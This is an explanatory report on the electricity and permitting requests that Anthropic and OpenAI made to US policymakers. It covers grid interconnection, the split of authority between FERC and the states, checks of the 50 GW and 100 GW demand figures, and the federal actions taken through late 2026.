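# What frontier AI developers have asked of US energy policy: Anthropic's "Build AI in America" and OpenAI's 100-gigawatt target

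## How a US data center gets its electricity, and who approves it

In 2025 two American AI companies asked the US government for more electricity and faster access to the grid. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its requests in July in *Build AI in America* (2025), which estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, wrote to the White House in October to ask for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Both companies addressed the federal government, but local governments, states and electric utilities make many of the decisions that delay a data center's power supply.

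### Capacity and energy

A data center is a building full of computer servers. About half of its electricity runs the computing equipment and about 40% runs the cooling, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026).

Planners usually describe a data center by its capacity, the most power it can draw at one moment, and a power plant by the most it can produce. Both are measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the capacity of a very large gas plant. The largest gas plant that developers planned to open in 2026, in Texas, has a capacity of 1,158 MW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

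Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1 GW data center running at full draw uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Its developer needs more than 1 GW of power plants, because no plant runs at full output all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its capacity. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% produces 6 gigawatt-hours on an average day, so the data center would need four such farms, plus batteries or other plants for the nights. A figure in gigawatts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to data center demand or power plant capacity, and which kind of plant.

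Statistics on actual use are given in units of energy. US data centers consumed 192 terawatt-hours (192,000 gigawatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to a Department of Energy study that Lawson and colleagues cite. Averaged over the year, that is a draw of about 22 GW.

### From an empty site to full power

A company that wants to run a 1 GW data center can buy power from the local utility, as most data centers do. It can also sign a contract with a particular power plant, which feeds the grid while the data center draws power from the grid. Or it can build a plant "behind the meter", on its own side of the utility's meter, and send the power straight to the servers. About a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on behind-the-meter plants, by an industry count that Lawson and colleagues cite, but only 2 GW of these plants were running by mid-2026. If the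 company chooses the utility, the utility may lack the spare plants and lines to serve it.

A company building a data center first needs land. On private land, the local government decides on zoning, sometimes alongside the state. Anthropic described zoning as a multiyear process and one of the most common reasons energy projects fail, though the survey behind that claim covered developers of wind and solar farms, which take up far more land than a data center. On federal land, the company needs a lease from the agency in charge, such as the Bureau of Land Management or the Department of Defense, but can skip state and local zoning. Because the lease is a federal decision, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the agency to review the project's environmental effects before approving anything. That review can also take years, but a federal agency controls its pace.

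Other environmental permits can apply on either kind of land. State authorities carry out much of the permitting under the federal Clean Air Act, the Army Corps of Engineers handles permits for wetlands, and endangered species or historic sites may each require a further review. The data center, the power plant and the transmission line each need their own permits. The time this takes varies too much by site to give a useful typical figure, but the company generally cannot start building until the permitting is finished. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, and estimated that one due to open in 2028 would need its preconstruction approvals in 2026.

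States also have most of the authority over new power plants. In some states, the utility owns both the plants and the wires, and a state utility commission approves its prices. Elsewhere, independent companies build plants and compete to sell electricity in a regional market. Federal agencies have a say over particular types of plant, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does over reactors. Many developers favor gas because operators can adjust a gas plant's output at will and, Lawson and colleagues estimate, builders can finish one in one to three years if local permits and equipment allow. But Anthropic noted in 2025 that the wait for American-made transformers and circuit breakers could reach about three years.

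Then the plant has to connect to the grid, a step called interconnection. Its developer files a request with the utility or with the grid operator, a regional body that runs the transmission grid and power market across many utilities. (The largest, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.) The request enters a queue. Engineers study whether the plant would threaten the grid's reliability and which improvements to the shared grid, called network upgrades, it would require, and they assign the costs. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement.

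Anthropic wrote that utilities' approvals for this step typically take four to six years, citing data that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had collected up to the end of 2022. In a later edition, *Queued Up*, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found that plants that opened in 2024 had taken a median of 55 months from request to commercial operation, up from 22 months for those that opened in 2008. That time includes much more than approvals. For plants of 20 MW or more, the median time from request to agreement was around 30 months. In a smaller sample, plants that opened in 2024 had taken another 35 months after the agreement. The time after the agreement was especially long in California, where Rand and colleagues attribute much of the delay to finding buyers for the power, to permits and to unfinished transmission lines. Anthropic's range fits the total time from request to operation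 better than the time utilities take for approvals.

The laboratory's newest edition, from July 2026, has somewhat worse numbers. The median plant needed well over three years to reach an agreement in 2025 and more than five to reach operation, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association, a utility trade group. Those medians leave out projects that failed. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026), from the company that supplies the laboratory's data, reported that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026.

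If the existing lines cannot carry another gigawatt to the site, the area also needs new transmission. State utility commissions usually approve the route, even for lines that cross state borders. According to Anthropic, new transmission projects since 2005 have taken more than ten years to complete on average. Long interstate lines take especially long to approve, so that average is a poor guide to how long the short link that a well-placed data center might need would take. Anthropic suggested picking sites where a few dozen miles of line within one state would be enough. A line that crosses only federal land needs no state or local transmission approval.

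The company still has to apply to the utility to connect the data center, which the industry calls a large load because it uses so much electricity. The utility's planners look at the relatively few hours of the year when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. The grid has room at most other times. If the planners find a risk of a shortfall in the peak hours, the company has to wait until the needed power plants or lines are built. A company that agrees to draw less power in those hours, making its data center a flexible or curtailable load, may be able to connect sooner.

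Lawrence Berkeley's figures cover only plants, and the wait for a load varies by utility. The study itself can be short. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, treated 60 to 90 days as timely in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Construction takes longer. Grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, Lawson and colleagues write, so a company can have a finished building that it can't run at full power.

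### Connecting a plant and connecting a load

The power plant and the data center may join the grid at the same substation, but different bodies of rules govern them.

FERC wrote the rules for connecting power plants to interstate transmission lines. In 1996, in Order No. 888, it required utilities that owned such lines to offer service on them to any customer on published, non-discriminatory terms. A utility that also owned plants could still hold back a competitor by delaying its plant's connection, so in 2003 FERC issued Order No. 2003, which set a standard procedure and contract for connecting plants above 20 MW. In 2023, in Order No. 2023, it required grid operators and utilities to study connection requests in groups, collect larger deposits from developers, and pay penalties if they finished studies late. FERC has also approved "fast tracks" that let several grid operators study selected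 plants ahead of their turn.

FERC has historically not exercised authority over how electricity users such as data centers connect to the grid, as the Department of Energy (2025) acknowledged in *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking*. Regulators have treated steel mills and refineries as retail customers under state oversight because they consume the power they buy, regardless of the amount, and the law firm Pillsbury explains that data centers inherited this treatment. Connection procedures therefore differ between utilities. NARUC (2025), which represents the state utility commissions, reported in *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* that by November 2025 at least 20 states had approved or were considering special terms for large electricity users, such as minimum contract lengths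 and financial commitments.

A data center still uses the interstate grid, though often indirectly. In PJM's territory, a utility can take transmission service on the data center's behalf and notify PJM of the new demand, and the companies that own the transmission lines may do most of the studies for the connection. FERC regulates that transmission service, and a state commission regulates the retail sale to the data center. The connection itself could be treated as part of either, and the question of which regulator has authority over it went largely untested while large loads were rarer.

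### Federal and state authority

Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935 to fill a gap in state regulation. In 1927, the Supreme Court had stopped Rhode Island from regulating the price at which a local plant sold power to a Massachusetts company, ruling that a state may not directly burden interstate commerce. The Act put such sales under a federal commission, the predecessor of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC now regulates transmission in interstate commerce and wholesale sales, meaning sales to buyers who resell the power. States regulate retail sales and local distribution, and they decide where most power plants and transmission lines may go. Most of Texas lies outside FERC's authority because its grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states, so a FERC rule on large loads would not apply to a data center there.

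The Department of Energy and the state commissions interpret this division of authority differently. In October 2025, the department argued that FERC has jurisdiction over a large load's connection to the transmission system, as it does over a power plant's, because the load connects to obtain transmission service. States would still regulate retail sales. The department relied on *New York v. FERC* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that FERC's authority over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the power goes to a reseller or directly to a consumer.

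NARUC replied that authority over retail service includes authority over the connection. It pointed to section 212(h) of the Act, which bars FERC from ordering transmission directly to end users. It also argued that state commissions balance the interests of households, businesses and industry when they set rates, and that federal control over service to one small class of customers would interfere with that. The 2002 case gives the states some support, because the Court let FERC decline to regulate transmission that utilities sell to retail customers in a package with the power.

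FERC took a narrower position than the department in its June 2026 order to PJM. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study the transmission service a large load requires, because those studies determine network upgrades, and the cost of the upgrades enters federally regulated transmission rates. It left to the states the terms of retail sales, the choice of which companies may sell to large customers, and the siting and construction of the data center. It declined to rule on other aspects of connecting large loads.

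### Three procedures for changing the rules

The Secretary of Energy cannot write FERC's rules, but Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act (*Initiation of rulemaking procedures before Commission* in the U.S. Code) allows the Secretary to propose a rule on any matter within FERC's jurisdiction. FERC must take final action by any reasonable deadline the Secretary sets, but it alone decides what that action is. *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), called the power "seldom-used". The Secretary's 2025 proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANOPR), which presents questions and principles to the public before any rule is formally proposed. FERC describes it as a "pre-proposal". A formal proposal and another round of comments would normally come before a final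 rule, which could bind utilities throughout FERC's territory.

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the utility or grid operator proposes new terms for its own territory. *Rates and charges; schedules; suspension of new rates* in the U.S. Code normally requires it to give FERC and the public 60 days' notice. A later subsection, which FindLaw reproduces, lets FERC hold a hearing on whether the terms are lawful and suspend them in the meantime for up to five months. This route suits a grid operator that already knows what terms it wants, but it doesn't help when an operator files no proposal.

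In that case, FERC can use section 206, titled *Power of Commission to fix rates and charges* in the U.S. Code, to examine terms already in force, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. Before it can set new terms, it must find the existing ones unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential. A general belief that better terms exist is not enough. FERC can open such a case with a show cause order, which requires a grid operator to justify its existing terms or explain how it would change them. In its June 2026 order, FERC gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to answer and other parties another 30 days to respond.

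A grid operator facing a section 206 case can still propose its own terms in a section 205 filing. FERC strongly encouraged PJM to do this, and said it would consider pausing the case for up to 90 days while PJM worked out a proposal with its members.

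## The figures: 50 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts a year

Anthropic's 50 GW is the total for AI data centers in 2028, while OpenAI's 100 GW is the capacity the whole country would add each year, for AI and other uses. Three years at OpenAI's rate would add 300 GW, but that can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure, partly because the generating capacity that data centers need depends on the power source. Running 50 GW of data centers at full power around the clock would take about 55 GW of nuclear plants or 200 GW of solar farms.

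### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts for AI

Anthropic reached its figure in two ways. One started from its own plans for training, the computation that produces a new AI model. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It expected "a handful" of US companies to need similar sites and estimated that training would need 20–25 GW in total, which implies four or five companies at 5 GW each. It then added inference, which is running finished models for users. Many forecasters expected inference to need about as much power as training, or more. If the two need equal power, the total is 40–50 GW, which puts Anthropic's "at least 50" at the top of the range.

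*2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that Anthropic cited on inference, projected that training would use 50% to 53% of the electricity consumed by AI servers in 2028. At 53%, the total would be slightly lower, at 38–47 GW.

The size of the training site matters far more. S&P Global reported that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, expected the largest training runs to need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. RAND, a research organization whose forecast of total demand Anthropic also used, expected up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. With 1–2 GW sites, the same four or five companies would need 4–10 GW for training, or 8–20 GW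 including inference.

The disagreement is largely about timing. The research group Epoch AI found that the power demand of the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company that needs 5 GW in 2030 needs only about 1 GW in 2028. The outside experts Anthropic cited expected a 5 GW site "by 2028-2030", and Anthropic chose the earliest of those years. Anthropic knew its own plans better than outsiders did, but in April 2026 the most advanced site of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank, was operating at only about 0.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

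In its other method, Anthropic started with outside forecasts of total demand in 2028 and narrowed them to the US share for AI. The table repeats this calculation.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2028 | Adjustment | US capacity for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 56 GW of AI computing equipment in the US | Add 25% for cooling and other overhead | 70 GW |
| RAND | 117 GW for AI worldwide | Take the US share, "almost half" | Just under 58 GW |
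| Shehabi and colleagues | 74–132 GW for all US data centers | Take the "bulk" used for AI, meaning over half | More than 37–66 GW |

The 25% for overhead comes from a worked example by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). The adjustment to RAND's figure is the weakest, because "almost half" is the US share of power used by all data centers, not just those used for AI. SemiAnalysis expected the US to have 56 of the world's 80 GW of AI computing equipment, or 70%. Applying that share to RAND's forecast gives 82 GW. These forecasts support "at least 50" better than Anthropic's own training plans do. The result also depends on a goal, since Anthropic assumed that the US must keep pace with the growth of AI worldwide.

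The Berkeley range of 74–132 GW measures capacity. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers would consume 325–580 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2028, an average draw of 37–66 GW, and calculated the capacity by assuming that data centers use 50% of it on average. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), attributes the low percentage to backup requirements and maintenance, and warns that it is poorly documented. Anthropic wrote that data centers would "operate using 74-132GW", which readers could easily mistake for their actual draw. If AI data centers also average 50%, then 50 GW of them would draw an average of 25 GW and consume 219 TWh a year.

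In March 2025, four months before *Build AI in America*, Anthropic asked the White House to set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts dedicated to AI by 2027. The July figure is more modest because it is a total and has a deadline one year later. The earlier target does not follow from Anthropic's training plans, since four or five 2 GW sites in 2027, doubled for inference, come to 16–20 GW.

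### OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year

Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed the target of 100 GW a year in the October letter to the White House. The new capacity would cover "baseline demands and grid retirements" as well as AI, but Lehane did not say how much each would need. OpenAI's own plans account for little of it, since the company had committed to a total of 10 GW of data centers through Stargate.

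The target also did not specify a type of plant, though the type greatly affects how much electricity the new capacity would supply. The capacity factors below are round numbers typical of US solar farms, efficient gas plants and reactors.

| 100 GW of new plants | Capacity factor | Average output | Energy a year | Share of 2026 US generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25% | 25 GW | 219 TWh | 5% |
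| Gas | 60% | 60 GW | 526 TWh | 12% |
| Nuclear | 90% | 90 GW | 788 TWh | 18% |

The last column uses the Energy Information Administration's forecast of about 4,390 TWh, from EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the International Energy Agency expects US demand to grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030, with data centers causing about half of the increase. Growth at that rate adds a little under 90 TWh a year. Even if all 100 GW were solar, it would produce more than twice as much, though part of it would have to replace retiring plants.

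In gigawatts of capacity alone, the US is already approaching OpenAI's target. Developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Plans can slip, and much of this capacity does not run around the clock. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) found that solar made up by far the largest share of the plants opened by August, followed by batteries, which only store electricity that other plants generate.

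A grid operator deciding whether it can serve another data center needs to know how much each plant can contribute when supply is tightest, which planners estimate as the plant's effective load carrying capability. A solar farm rates poorly if shortages are most likely after sunset, and each additional farm rates worse because it produces at the same hours as the others. A four-hour battery helps with short shortages but adds less once the grid has enough batteries to cover them. *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), projects that the US will add barely 15 GW a year by this measure, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. It projects less than 10 GW of new gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. The country could therefore build 100 GW of capacity a year and still be unable to connect the data centers that OpenAI wants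 to build.

The generation mix may change. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that planned gas capacity was comparable to planned solar and wind capacity after adjusting for capacity factors. Many of those gas plants still need turbines, which are in short supply.

### The "electron gap" with China

OpenAI based its case for the target on what it called the "electron gap". Lehane wrote that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the US added 51 GW. Anthropic similarly compared more than 400 GW in China with several dozen in the US.

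According to official Chinese statistics, solar made up about 277 GW of the 2024 additions and wind about 80 GW, together more than four-fifths of the total. At a capacity factor of 25%, that much solar produces 69 GW on average. The 429 GW therefore overstates how much steady power China gained, and gas or nuclear plants could match the output with far fewer gigawatts. China's lead is still large when measured in energy. Its electricity demand grew by 7% in 2024 and accounted for more than half of the growth in global demand, according to the IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*.

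Little of that growth came from AI. The IEA attributed almost half of China's additional demand in 2022–2024 to industry and only about 3% to data centers. Chinese data centers consumed a little over 100 TWh in 2024, compared with 192 TWh in the US. Chip supply also constrained China's data centers. Patel and colleagues called China the best country at building new power generation, but noted that US export controls aimed to deny it nearly all advanced AI chips. The comparison is more persuasive as a warning about later years. If China gets enough chips, it may be able to power them sooner than the US can, because plants and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centers.

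OpenAI's letter also got a percentage wrong. It described China's 429 GW as more than half of global "electricity growth", then gave the US contribution as "51 GW, or 12%". But 51 GW is 12% of China's figure, not the world total. If 429 GW was just over half of the world total, the US share was only about 6%. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a post published the same day, correctly described the 51 GW as roughly one-eighth of China's increase.

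The confusion goes back to OpenAI's September policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which gave China "more than half" of global electricity growth and the US 12%. Its footnote for both shares links to an IEA page where "more than half" refers to growth in electricity demand and 12% does not appear. The IEA's growth rates put the US share of demand growth at roughly 7% if US demand grew by 2% in 2024, as the agency first reported, or 10% if it grew by 2.8%, the figure in the IEA's later *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. OpenAI may have started from a similar estimate of demand and later applied it to capacity. The error does not affect the 429 and 51 GW figures, but it makes the US share of new capacity look about twice as large as it was, which weakens OpenAI's argument.

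### Newer forecasts and their critics

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the US, with a combined 15.7 GW of computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%, which brings the total to 19–24 GW, less than half of the 50 GW figure for US AI. The true US total could be well above this range, since Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

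Recent forecasts make Anthropic's 50 GW figure look reasonable, and possibly low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data center additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. Smith and colleagues project that all US data centers will consume 464 TWh in 2028. At their assumed 50% utilization, that requires 106 GW of grid connections, 62 GW more than in 2024. AI could reach 50 GW by taking four-fifths of that increase, even without counting the AI data centers that already existed in 2024. But average draw increases by only 31 GW, so 50 GW is plausible for AI's grid connections but too high as a forecast of its power use.

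Critics object that many demand forecasts count data centers that nobody will build. A developer can ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a site, and each utility may add it to its forecast. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) agrees that forecasts based on connection requests are too high. It also finds that the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts for 2030 exceeds the current electricity demand of California and Florida combined.

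The objection applies less to the forecasts Anthropic used. RAND extrapolated from chip production, and each chip can go into only one data center. The Berkeley researchers counted shipments of computing equipment, partly to avoid including projects that had not yet chosen a power provider. The objection applies more to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), which raised its 2030 forecast by 52%, to 118 GW, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Yet Smith and colleagues' shipment data led to a higher figure for 2030, 148 GW of grid connections. Leaving out speculative projects therefore does not guarantee a low forecast, though the two measures of capacity may not match exactly.

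Shipment data also have problems. Smith and colleagues report that analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising their revenue forecasts, because they now expect companies to buy fewer, more powerful chips. Because location data are lacking, the Berkeley model also assumes that every custom AI chip goes to the US, although Google runs some of its chips abroad. Reducing chip shipments by 15% lowers the 2030 projection from 649 to 578 TWh.

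The laboratory has also underestimated demand. In 2016 its researchers expected data centers' electricity use to stay flat through 2020, but the growth of AI servers pushed it up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) points out that overestimating demand can lead utilities to build plants and lines that ratepayers have to fund, while underestimating it raises the risk of blackouts.

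## What Anthropic and OpenAI asked the government to do

Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests overlap a good deal, and most of the differences come from the companies' different goals. Anthropic wanted power for a few very large training sites by 2028, so it asked mainly for steps the executive branch could take without a new law. OpenAI wanted much more electricity across the whole country, and several of its requests needed Congress.

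### Permits and land

Anthropic worked backwards from 2028 and allowed up to two years for construction, so it set June 2026 as the target for environmental approvals. That was less than a year after it published its requests. State and local zoning can easily take longer, and the federal government has little power to speed it up.

Anthropic therefore proposed that the Defense and Energy Departments lease some of their land for data centers, ideally in the West, near land that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) could lease for power plants. A NEPA review would replace zoning on this federal land, a trade that Anthropic called "highly advantageous for builders". Developers could still choose private land.

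The company then suggested ways to shorten the review. In a "programmatic" review, agencies would study the general environmental effects of AI data centers once, before anyone had picked a site, and reuse the findings for each project. Agencies could create more categorical exclusions, which let a project skip further study if projects of its type normally have no significant environmental effect. They could also reuse existing studies, such as a 2024 BLM review of solar development that covers more than 30 million acres. How much time this saves depends on the site, since a general study can't establish whether a particular aquifer can spare the water or whether a power line would cross an endangered species' habitat.

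For most other federal permits, Anthropic relied on developers choosing sites away from wetlands, endangered species and historic places. It also asked the Army Corps of Engineers for a nationwide wetlands permit for data centers, which would spare many projects an individual application.

OpenAI asked for more changes under the pollution laws. In the October letter, Lehane asked for faster certifications under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, which lets a state block a federally permitted project that would violate its water quality standards. He also asked that projects critical to grid reliability get a fast track through the Clean Air Act's New Source Review, the permit that a large new source of air pollution needs before construction, and he sought uniform rules for data centers' backup generators. Anthropic wanted to make it easier for data centers to run those generators outside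 emergencies.

OpenAI also endorsed the SPEED Act, a bipartisan House bill to shorten NEPA reviews and limit lawsuits over them. The bill would affect pipelines, mines and highways as well as data centers. Anthropic suggested only a narrow exemption from NEPA, for AI data centers on federal sites.

### Power lines

A data center on federal land may still need a transmission line to reach its power plants. Anthropic described two ways to build one without state approval. A developer could route the line entirely across federal land, or the Department of Energy (DOE) could become a partner in a private company's line under section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 or section 40106 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The legal argument for the second option is that a state can regulate a federal agency only if Congress allows it, and Congress did not allow it in the 2005 act.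 DOE could then approve the line itself. Section 1222 applies only where the Western Area or Southwestern Power Administration, two federal power agencies, operates.

The argument comes from DOE's 2016 analysis of a line that Clean Line Energy Partners wanted to build from Oklahoma to Tennessee. DOE agreed to take part, but the partnership ended in 2018 with the line unbuilt, a discouraging precedent for a company that wants to move quickly. Anthropic had much shorter lines in mind, which should face fewer opponents. It wanted developers rather than ratepayers to cover the cost.

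OpenAI put more emphasis on long lines between regions. These often stall because each region that would benefit would prefer that the others pay. Lehane asked FERC to write stronger cost-sharing rules under its existing powers. He also asked Congress to expand FERC's "backstop" siting authority, which lets it approve a line that a state has rejected or delayed in corridors that DOE designates. Anthropic wanted more of these corridors near data centers but warned that the required studies would take too long to help by 2028.

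Both companies also wanted existing lines to carry more power through grid-enhancing technologies, such as sensors that show when a line can safely carry more. Lehane proposed grants for these technologies, while Anthropic wanted a FERC rule requiring utilities to install them. A requirement makes sense because many utilities earn a regulated return on what they invest, so they have little reason to choose a cheap sensor over an expensive new line.

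### Connecting to the grid

Anthropic doubted that its largest data centers could operate without the grid. The biggest US nuclear plants produce only about 4 to 4.5 GW, so a developer would struggle to build 5 GW of generation beside a data center by 2028. The company instead wanted new power plants to be connected to the grid in two or three years, down from four to six.

Utilities would have to do most of this work. Anthropic suggested that they automate their studies, assess more projects together, study expected demand in advance and prioritize projects critical for national security. They could also auction places in the queue and split the proceeds between themselves and the developers who gave up their places. Lehane asked for automatic enforcement when utilities miss FERC's study deadlines, and a fast track for simple projects such as batteries.

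Faster studies alone probably wouldn't meet Anthropic's target, because much of the delay comes after the connection agreement, when a plant may still be waiting for a transformer or a buyer.

If cooperation failed, Anthropic wanted the government to consider compelling utilities to act. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the President prioritize some orders for goods and services for national defense. Anthropic argued that a grid connection is such a service, so the President could require utilities to connect training sites by a set date. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy". The Secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days.

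Anthropic called these powers a last resort and acknowledged that they could be operationally and politically difficult to use. It wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act only for frontier training sites that needed the connection and had no other way to get it. The emergency authority looks like an especially poor fit, because companies plan data centers years ahead and lenders may hesitate to finance one whose connection could lapse after 90 days.

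OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, but to get equipment, including gas turbines, large transformers and switchgear. Neither use adds much supply by itself. If a data center gets the next transformer, another customer has to wait longer for one.

Both companies also asked for money and training. Anthropic proposed loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment, government reserves of transformers and turbines, and support for apprenticeships. Lehane asked the government to extend manufacturing tax credits to AI servers and data centers, and to create a reserve of raw materials such as copper and aluminum. He estimated in the letter that OpenAI's own five-year plans would require 20% of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics.

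### Connecting sooner by using less at peak times

OpenAI's most distinctive request on grid connection was for regulators to speed up connections for data centers that can reduce their power draw when the grid is strained. Anthropic included the idea in its list of utility reforms, but OpenAI also committed to reducing its own draw. OpenAI wrote that it was already using and designing systems to take training runs offline at short notice. Training is easier to interrupt than inference because a company can save its progress and resume later, whereas inference serves users who are waiting for answers.

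Lehane pointed to "Connect and Manage", an approach that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, developed for power plants. ERCOT connects a plant before all the transmission upgrades are ready, and the plant must reduce its output when the lines are full. Lehane proposed similar terms for large loads, which would connect early and reduce their consumption as the grid neared its limits.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much demand this could accommodate. The researchers took nine years of hourly demand data from 22 of the largest grid areas, which serve 95% of US load. They added a constant new load in each area and calculated how often it would push total demand above the seasonal peaks that planners already prepare for. The new load would have to cut back in those hours.

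| Energy the new load gives up in a year | New load the grid could take | Equivalent time fully switched off | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours | 2.5 hours |

Most cuts would be partial, so they would affect more hours than the third column suggests. Even the smallest estimate is well above Anthropic's 50 GW. It equals 10% of national peak demand, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*.

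But these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke center that published the study, calls it a "first-order estimate". Norris and colleagues did not model transmission limits, and data centers cluster in places where the lines may already be full. S&P Global reported that PJM could take 18 GW at 0.5% curtailment, but northern Virginia may not be able to take the share its developers want. Plants also close for maintenance in spring and autumn, so some of the capacity built for the summer peak is unavailable then. Growing demand from other customers also uses up spare capacity.

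Another objection is environmental. A data center told to cut its draw may switch to diesel generators instead of doing less computing, and the Nicholas Institute has noted concern that generators meant for rare emergencies could run more often. It suggested batteries, renewables, natural gas or cleaner diesel products as alternatives. OpenAI's plan to pause training would avoid this problem, but a rule that only requires data centers to draw less from the grid would still allow them to use diesel.

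### What the government had done by December 2026

The executive branch acted on several of the requests in July 2025, the month Anthropic published its report, when President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers adding more than 100 MW of demand. The order directed agencies to identify categorical exclusions, the Army Corps to consider a nationwide permit, and the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to make land available. Its list of covered infrastructure included gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not solar or wind. Anthropic had wanted developers to be free to choose any energy source, and thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical for the next few years.

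DOE named four sites for data centers that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Only Idaho has the large areas of BLM land that Anthropic's plan depended on. At the other three sites, a developer could avoid local zoning for the data center itself but would probably still need state approval for a new transmission line to distant power plants.

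The SPEED Act passed the House in December 2025 and then remained in the Senate. In September 2026, four senators released a larger bill that kept its main ideas, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). In *Permitting the AI Bubble*, a newsletter article opposing BAAJA, Johnson (2026) matched the bill's text to the demands of a pro-data-center coalition and found that it contained the SPEED Act's provisions, limits on state water certifications, and new rules for transmission.

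Trump signed BAAJA on December 3, 2026. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge its environmental review in court, down from as long as six years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Only parties that commented during the review can sue, and a court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency but can't cancel the approval. Nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act will last ten years instead of five. The law also makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits, a priority for renewable energy groups according to Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026).

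OpenAI got much of what it wanted on power lines. The law expands federal authority to site and approve some interstate lines. Representative Josh Harder said the law's cost-sharing provisions were probably its most important part, as reported in *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026). The September text also included a version of Anthropic's proposed technology mandate, a rulemaking to require advanced transmission technologies, according to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026). FERC now has to fit these tasks into its schedule, and *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026) identified their order as the main question.

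BAAJA came too late for Anthropic's timetable, whose dates the company had described as notional targets rather than forecasts. DOE chose its sites about five months before the December 2025 target. It is harder to tell how many projects on federal land met the June 2026 targets, which called for finished environmental reviews of data centers, solar farms and power lines. The law cannot have helped them, and agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. A data center approved that month would open between December 2028 and June 2029 if it took 18 to 24 months to build.

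### Local consent and environmental review

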